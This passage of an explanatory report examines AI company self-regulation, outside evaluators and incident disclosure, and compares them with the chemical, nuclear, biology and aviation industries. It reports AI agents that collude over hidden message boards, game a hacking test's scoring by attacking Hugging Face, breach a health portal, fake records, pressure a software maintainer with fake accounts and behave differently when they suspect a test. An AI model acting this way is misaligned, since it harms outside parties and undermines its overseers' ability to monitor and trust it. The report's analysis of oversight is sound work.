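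Suppose Anthropic had falsely described its safety controls in the filing, and its shares fell from $83 to $60 when the truth came out. The loss would be $23 on each of about 980 million shares, or more than $22 billion. That is far more than the fines under California's SB 53, so securities law is by far the largest financial threat to Anthropic if the safety statements in its filing are false. For later statements, such as a blog post or an interview, investors would have to show intent or recklessness.

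Under securities law, though, companies are liable for deceiving investors, not for creating danger. A company that candidly warns of a catastrophe and then causes one may owe its shareholders nothing, which helps explain why lawyers write 93 pages of warnings. Any damages also go to investors rather than to the people a model has harmed.

Shareholders can sometimes sue directors for neglecting safety. After two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed and killed 346 people, shareholders accused the directors of failing to monitor safety, and insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million in a 2021 settlement. Such a case could push an AI company's board to ask about escaped agents before they cause damage, but shareholders normally win only if directors ignored obvious warnings or never set up a way to hear them.

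Gadinis expects investors' routine questions to matter too. He thinks listed companies reveal more because they want investors' trust, not only because the law requires it. Anthropic provided an early example when it stated in its amended filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. OpenAI is private and has no duty to file comparable reports, so staying private to protect its safety decisions also lets it avoid some scrutiny of them.

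### The share price and the delay

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on November 30, the day Amodei announced the training delay, WPXI reported. One day's price move is weak evidence that investors reward restraint.

The announcement came on only the stock's seventh day of trading. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the shares had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before and had recovered to about $92 by the last close before the announcement. They had already gained more than 10% without any news of a delay. Amodei also published his proposals for legislation that day, and traders may have liked rules that would slow Anthropic's rivals. Or they may have taken the delay as a sign that the company felt secure in its lead.

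To isolate the effect, a researcher would compare the stock's rise with that day's changes in similar companies' share prices and with the stock's normal daily swings. Seven days of trading is too short to establish those normal swings. Even a clear result would apply only to a short delay that also served the company's own security.

Shareholders could not remove Amodei over a falling share price, because the founders control the votes. A lower price could still hurt Anthropic by making it more expensive to raise money through new shares and by reducing the value of its employees' stock, which might lead them to leave for a rival. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told La Nación that the real test comes when public benefit becomes costly. That test would be whether Anthropic kept to a delay that drove its share price down.

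### Does outside money make restraint temporary?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's fears are sincere but thinks his commercial ambitions matter more to him, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its safety proposals whenever they hinder the company. Nine months before it listed, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which fits that prediction. But nobody has shown that investors asked for the change, and the founders, who also wanted to stay at the frontier, might have made it anyway.

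Amodei replies that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He gives no figure in his essay, so outsiders cannot check how much. According to KSL, some critics suspected that he and Altman had called for a slowdown to impress investors before their companies' stock market listings. If they were right, the market rewards at least the appearance of caution. Their suspicion is also an inference, and it fits Altman badly, since he postponed his company's listing in the same week.

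Investors' views on regulation are better documented. KSL reported that founders and funders at an October event in San Francisco, one of a series organised by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said the government's hands-off approach would bring higher profits to companies building AI for defence and security. These speakers don't represent all shareholders, and they were discussing the law, not any one laboratory's tests. Still, if a developer wants binding rules, some of the industry's backers may lobby against them.

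The best argument that investors could favour safety applies to those who own shares in companies across the economy. A pension fund with shares in Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic gains little when one of them takes customers from another, but it would lose heavily if an AI disaster damaged the whole economy. Such a fund should therefore want all four to be careful. So far this is a theory about what large investors should want, and they would have trouble acting on it because founders can outvote them at all four companies.

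## Can outsiders tell whether an AI company is keeping its word?

Shareholders, customers and legislators can react only to what they hear about, and in 2026 they heard about several serious incidents months late. Since September, Anthropic and OpenAI have given more outsiders access, and METR has found things at both companies that nobody could have learned from public documents. But the companies still choose who gets access, and they can remove evidence from what those outsiders publish.

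### How the incidents of 2026 came out

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw. In July OpenAI gave the test to tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into that way. Agents stuck on those programs looked for ways to cheat.

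Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. On July 8, agents began leaving one another messages in an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. By the afternoon of July 11, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. They seem to have been trying to find out how the scoring worked more than to steal the answers.

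Hugging Face and OpenAI had both publicly disclosed the trouble by July 21, but it had started earlier. In August OpenAI told the Black Hat security conference that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

The table gives the dates for this and other incidents. A dash marks a date that is not known.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
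| OpenAI agents use message boards in training | From May | – | August, at Black Hat |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | – | September 18, after a newspaper's inquiry |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | June | – | September, to the Australian government |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July | By July 16, by Hugging Face | July 16 (the breach) and July 21 (OpenAI's role) |
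| Claude attacks a real software project during a British government test | July | – | Full account in October |
| Claude models break into outside systems in four tests | – | – | Between July 30 and September 9 |
| One of Anthropic's safety filters has a gap | Lasted eleven months | Only afterwards | August 14, in a risk report |

The Medicare case is the most worrying for governments. The portal held data from Australia's public health insurance system, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach for at least two months. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Hugging Face, a technology company, could tell something was wrong because hundreds of agents were attacking it at once, but a health department may not notice a brief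 visit from a single agent. It would then depend on the developer to tell it.

Anthropic's four cases had a simpler cause. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. This was fairly candid, since the company could have blamed the configuration error alone. Anthropic first disclosed the incidents nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and Meta and Google confirmed break-ins by their own models later. OpenAI's announcement seems to have prompted the other companies to investigate, or at least to disclose, their own incidents.

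Outsiders can't tell how complete these disclosures are. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune, but California's lawsuit alleges 80 or more losses of control. The two counts may be based on different definitions, and reconciling them would require OpenAI's own records.

### What six days at OpenAI could settle

OpenAI invited the three investigators for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in all. They took no payment. They spoke to nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of what an agent did and how it reasoned. They saw much more than any outsider had seen of such an incident before, which let them correct and expand their account on each visit.

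Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company had investigated itself. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that their work began a week before the Black Hat talk. So the parties had set these limits, which also excluded the message boards in training, before the public knew about the boards.

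The investigators also could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used that model. They had far too many transcripts to read, so they analysed them with another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, though all the fakes the investigators found were small experiments.

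In July, METR had listed what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, the list includes running every model involved, trying to reproduce the behaviour, interviewing staff and searching the training data for earlier examples. The investigators got the interviews and most of the records, but not the main model or its training data. OpenAI published its own technical report in the same week, as Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) notes, but the three investigators had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims.

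They therefore established in impressive detail what the agents had done. But the seven questions did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards matched its description of them, which is mainly what someone would want to know when asking whether OpenAI had kept its word.

### What Anthropic published and what METR saw

Several companies publish safety documents with each new model, and Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports on the company as a whole. The 186-page report it released on August 14 covers February to July. In it, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and admitted to the eleven-month gap in its filter.

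METR has checked the part of these reports that deals with AI speeding up AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

For the August report, METR could compare the public version with a private one. According to the public version, AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be above two, but that the estimate was more likely too high than too low. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and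 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public sentence was misleading, though not false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold, and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers could not have learned this from the report's 186 public pages, and METR's review came out almost twelve weeks later.

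According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not.

METR published a longer study alongside the review on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the analysis.

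The main measure was an index that combines many test scores into one number. Anthropic's best models have improved on it about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The statistical range is 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic understated its earlier progress or tunes its models less to such tests. METR settled on "around twice" and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

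METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff rated themselves about 12 times as productive with AI. METR gave these polls little weight because people answered quickly and because speeding up an engineer does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Public data would have shown much less. The estimate included models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists their codenames. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that the rate had hardly changed apart from one jump.

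### The missing evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that, before publication, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators could still give their main conclusions and describe the kind of evidence removed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's admission that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

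Anthropic told METR that the cuts aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show rivals how to achieve it, adding to the risks METR worries about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement.

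This is a good reason to keep the evidence from rivals, and therefore from the public, but not from everyone except METR. A regulator or a second evaluator could read the full version in confidence and say whether they agreed with METR's conclusion. A second opinion matters here because METR admits that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

METR published an awkward finding two weeks before Anthropic's share sale, which is some evidence of its independence. The evidence is imperfect because investors may have been pleased to hear that the company was improving its models twice as fast. Cotra said at the time that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic announced five days later that it had met the threshold, but by then it had already promised its own analysis, so METR may have influenced the decision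 without forcing it.

### Who gets in, and on whose terms

McCandlish said that study was separate from the embedded evaluators Amodei promised in September. The table lists the main arrangements Anthropic and OpenAI have made since then.

| Evaluator | Company | What it may examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Most internal systems, through six resident staff | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can cut narrow categories of information |
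| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and behaviour, with less access than METR | Less than METR |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, through a team of six for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for cuts, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

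OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo on November 16. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models while OpenAI trains them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators and its willingness to do this voluntarily. But he says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

One of Apollo's terms shows how a company can limit what an outside evaluator publishes without having a veto. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a safety test. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the public report, but it also means that a true account from a single employee may never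 be published.

The terms of outside reviews have still improved. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and they could not disclose what OpenAI had cut, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had since become more open in negotiations.

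Companies have some reason to worry about leaks. An evaluator may work for several competitors, and its staff may later join one of them. Anthropic usually keeps the design of its models from METR for this reason, and METR's team there cannot share its work even with colleagues on other Anthropic projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Attackers also target evaluators. In August METR disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

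Nobody outside the two companies can stop them from ending these arrangements. Presumably, Anthropic can decline to renew METR's invitation, and OpenAI can do the same when Apollo's four months are over. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its examiners. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He sells security services, but he is surely right that six people can read only a small part of what a company of thousands writes.

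METR also does much of this work alone. It is now working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and earlier in the year its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If METR consistently misses some kind of problem, the public may miss it across the whole industry.

### Are the chosen evaluators independent?

Critics of private auditors compare them with accountants, who can lose a client by being too strict. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports this objection, and also that METR is funded by individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. It does not need Anthropic's money, but it does need access and free use of the models,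 which only the companies can give. This dependence gives the companies some influence over METR, though less than paying it a fee would.

The objection applies much more strongly to Accenture. Anthropic's own criteria, as Clubic summarises them, require an evaluator to have no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses, a standard Accenture does not meet.

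The best evidence on whether such ties matter comes from a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and send the results to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

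The researchers took 473 factories and left about half of them under the old system. For the rest, they changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the factory had no hold over them.
- Independent engineers went back to some factories without warning the auditors and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

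Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed. The same auditors reported more honestly at factories in the experimental group than at factories that paid them directly. The factories in the experimental group then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

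Together the changes worked very well, but the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The finding applies most directly to auditors hired by companies, such as those required by Illinois law and the White House accord. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators falsify results the way many auditors in Gujarat did.

Some of the design would transfer easily. The six companies that signed the accord could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors, without waiting for a law. New York already plans to charge large developers for the cost of its AI office, and a legislature could fund auditors the same way.

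Randomly assigning evaluators to AI companies would achieve less than randomly assigning auditors did in Gujarat, which had many auditors to choose from. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and most of them already work with the companies.

Repeat measurements are harder still. An engineer can put a probe into the same chimney a few weeks later and get a comparable number, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is safe enough. Repeat checks would suit narrower claims, such as whether a company warned a victim within the time it had promised, or whether a figure in a public report matches the private one. METR did this kind of check when it compared the two August reports, and found a publicly stated figure just below a round number, although the private evidence was much less clear-cut.

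In Gujarat, a court had made the audits compulsory, and the regulator could close a factory that polluted badly. The factories probably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports. Under the accord, an accurate report would instead go to a committee of the company's own board.

### Government testers, employees and rivals

Government institutes avoid the problem of fees because taxpayers fund them, but they have had accidents of their own. In July Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and some safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model was no less likely to attack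 after being told that the target was a real and unrelated person.

Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it does in ordinary use, so good test results are less reassuring than they used to be. Evaluators who can observe a company's day-to-day use of its models have an advantage here over any institute that tests from outside.

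A company's employees know more about it than any visitor. If the New York Times is right that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal warnings months before the break-ins, someone at the company could have told the public in the spring, though at some risk. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public.

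California's SB 53 now protects some whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish an employee for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who found a hidden breach might not qualify, and an embedded evaluator probably wouldn't either, because evaluators work for someone else. The law also protects reports to officials and managers, but not leaks to a newspaper.

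The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveys companies about their whistleblowing policies, but a written policy does not show whether staff trust it. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. These might be the safest way for a worried employee to speak, provided managers do not learn who said what. Apollo's rule about confirmation makes that anonymity difficult to protect, since asking OpenAI to confirm a story may reveal who told it.

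Rival companies could also warn one another. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, which by 2024 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about security flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. Such exchanges can be franker than a public report because the members all have similar secrets to protect. But the public may learn nothing from them, and no member has to admit an embarrassing accident. If Google noticed in May that Gemini had got into other companies' systems, a warning then would have given OpenAI about two months to check its own test environments before the attack on Hugging Face.

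## How has self-regulation worked in other hazardous industries?

Chemical manufacturers, nuclear utilities, biologists and aircraft makers have all policed themselves in some form. The results depended heavily on who could punish a company that ignored the rules. A nuclear utility faced a regulator that could shut its plant, while a chemical company could neglect its industry's safety programme with almost no consequences.

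### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster also hurt other chemical companies, because most of the public did not distinguish between them. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 by requiring its members to join a programme called Responsible Care.

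Members adopted six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures but let each company choose its own targets. A company could meet a duty to keep reducing waste by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had expelled nobody by 2000.

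King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used a federal inventory in which factories must report their toxic emissions, and followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

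Members of Responsible Care were already dirtier than comparable firms, and after 1990 they improved more slowly. The difference in their rate of improvement was about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. A stricter test, which looked only at changes within the same firm, found no significant difference, but few firms had joined or left, so there was little data to detect one. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care did not help than that it did harm.

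Total emissions still fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large cuts that the programme had not caused. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but its figures cover only members, so they cannot show how much of that reduction the programme caused.

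Comparing members with non-members can also mislead, because a firm that expects trouble cutting pollution may join to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey leads Dow to join, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, even though nobody in Louisiana has pressured it.

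They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of progress. The exact figure is uncertain, but neither this paper nor an earlier draft found that members polluted less. The draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found increases of 7% to 9% in pollution per employee, and only in some of its tests.

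Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by contrast, estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched each member plant with a similar non-member, gave a reduction less than a quarter as large.

The likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, whereas legal emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Members seem to have used the programme to learn how to protect themselves. If AI companies behave the same way, shared standards should help most with security against theft, which every developer already wants, and least with risks that fall mainly on outsiders.

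### What outside certification added

In 2002, Responsible Care's managers replaced the old codes with a new management system and a security programme that outsiders verified, its vice-president told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every member needed a certificate from an outside auditor. King later wrote that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox had helped the programme achieve its promise (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

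Later studies have not found the improvement. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect of certification on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so that study could have missed a modest benefit.

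Better auditing did reduce pollution in the Gujarat experiment, where auditors measured chimney emissions and reported to a regulator that could close the factory. Responsible Care's auditors mainly certified that a company had a management system and followed it, which may explain the different results. Under the White House accord, auditors are supposed to assess whether an AI company's controls work, which could mean either kind of audit. An auditor who only checks that a control exists would probably achieve as little as the chemical industry's auditors did.

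The programme reassured investors. Before it began, an accident at one chemical company hurt the share prices of others with similar operations. Those losses became much smaller once the programme started, according to Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. In it, King worries that such schemes may win more trust than they deserve, and he has good evidence for this on pollution. But investors were reacting to accidents, and if members did have fewer of them, investors had some reason to be calmer.

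### How nuclear utilities inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to police its own standards of excellence, in addition to obeying stricter federal rules. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that their chief executives oversee.

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the first in-depth account of how INPO changed the nuclear industry. The title refers to the risk that another serious accident at any plant might have turned the public against all the utilities, which made each utility's future depend on the least careful operator. Officials told Rees that before 1979 each utility had kept to itself.

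*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) examines the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil drilling. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. A team of about 20 spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

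Each plant then received a grade from 1, the best, to 5, which meant a shutdown. No plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. INPO kept the grades from the public but read them out once a year at a closed meeting with the heads of all 26 utilities. An executive whose plant had scored a 4 had to explain it immediately. At dinner that evening, in front of a larger audience, INPO congratulated the plants that had scored a 1.

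A bad grade was embarrassing and also expensive, because the utilities' mutual insurer could see the grades and charged badly rated plants more. The insurer also required utilities to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent supervision. A utility that left INPO would probably have lost its cover, so membership, though nominally voluntary, had become almost compulsory.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can close them, stood behind this system. INPO has no legal power, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. But the NRC's resident inspectors had to read INPO's reports at the plant and make sure that the utility had told the NRC about every significant safety problem in them. They could not take the reports away or use them as grounds for regulatory action. This let INPO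 speak frankly to a utility while making sure the NRC knew about serious dangers.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO needed the regulator. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported severe problems there, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and inspected the plant again, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not do enough to fix them. The NRC ordered the company to shut down the reactors in March 1987. The company then submitted a plan for restarting them, and a panel convened by INPO condemned it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

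The oil spill commission credits this episode with establishing INPO's authority. It showed other utilities that INPO could help end a chief executive's career. But more than two years of private pressure from well-informed peers had failed, and the company gave way only after it lost the right to run its reactors. King and Lenox report that Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

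Devanney, a commentator who is scornful of the NRC, credits financial incentives instead. The federal Price-Anderson Act makes all reactor owners help pay for a large accident at any one reactor, which gave them a reason to inspect each other whatever the government did. The insurance rules support his argument, but Peach Bottom had the same insurer and shared liability, and these did not fix its problems.

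### How much did INPO achieve?

After 1980, American nuclear plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns and produced more power. The record since Three Mile Island looks much better than anything economists have found for Responsible Care. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every utility joined at about the same time, leaving researchers without the non-members they could use for comparison in the chemical industry. The NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979, which could explain some of the improvement.

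INPO and the NRC did not catch every problem in time. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, wrote in slides about the institute that self-regulation is "not perfect and not sufficient".

INPO's secrecy also kept some safety warnings from the public. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had decided not to warn the industry about a safety problem because INPO had already done so. The utilities still got the warnings, but INPO does not publish its notices as the NRC does. GAO also found that the NRC had cut back one type of inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing something similar. A government that welcomes private evaluators into AI companies could likewise cut back its own warnings and inspections.

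The nuclear industry's newest companies may not take part in self-regulation. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that only one of nine firms in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belongs to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Established utilities formed INPO just after the Three Mile Island accident showed them how much they could lose. A start-up racing to build its first reactor has less to lose and did not go through that experience.

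### The Asilomar pause

Biologists halted some of their own experiments, which neither the chemical nor the nuclear programme attempted. In the early 1970s they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including those with animal viruses.

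The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the danger. No one is known to have broken the pause. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of American biology, made the precautions a condition of its grants.

Several things made this pause easier than one in AI would be:

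- It was short, and it covered a few kinds of experiment. Most biologists could carry on with other work.
- Few laboratories had the skill to break it, and their leaders knew each other.
- Scientists wanted to publish, so anyone who cheated would eventually have had to hide the result or confess.
- Almost nobody was making money from the technique. Genentech, the first major company to use it, began in 1976.

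The public funders could also cut off a laboratory that defied them, although they had not threatened to. Compliance became less certain once commercial stakes rose. In 1977, researchers competing to clone the insulin gene at the University of California, San Francisco, used carrier DNA before the government had certified it. They destroyed the material after realising the problem, but the public learned of the breach only months later.

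Like Asilomar, Anthropic's six-week training delay in 2026 was short and allowed other work to continue. But AI companies don't have to publish how they trained a model, and their main funders are investors who want them to go faster.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a strong regulator, and no airliner can enter service in the United States without its approval. The FAA lacks the staff to check every part of a design, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of it on the agency's behalf. This arrangement usually works well, and commercial flying became extremely safe under it.

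Self-regulation failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing was rushing to compete with a new Airbus model, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. During development it made MCAS much more powerful, but key FAA officials did not know this, and the pilots' manual did not mention the software. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed.

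In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. A House committee found in 2020 that the FAA's system of delegating work to Boeing employees had put staff in a difficult position. In an internal survey from 2016, 39% of respondents who did this work said they had felt undue pressure.

The FAA could have refused to approve the Boeing 737 MAX at any time, but it had come to depend on Boeing for the facts it needed to use that power. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysis suggested that, without a fix, up to 15 more could follow over the life of the fleet, yet it let the MAX keep flying. Regulators in China and Europe grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, which is a good argument for having more than one authority able to act.

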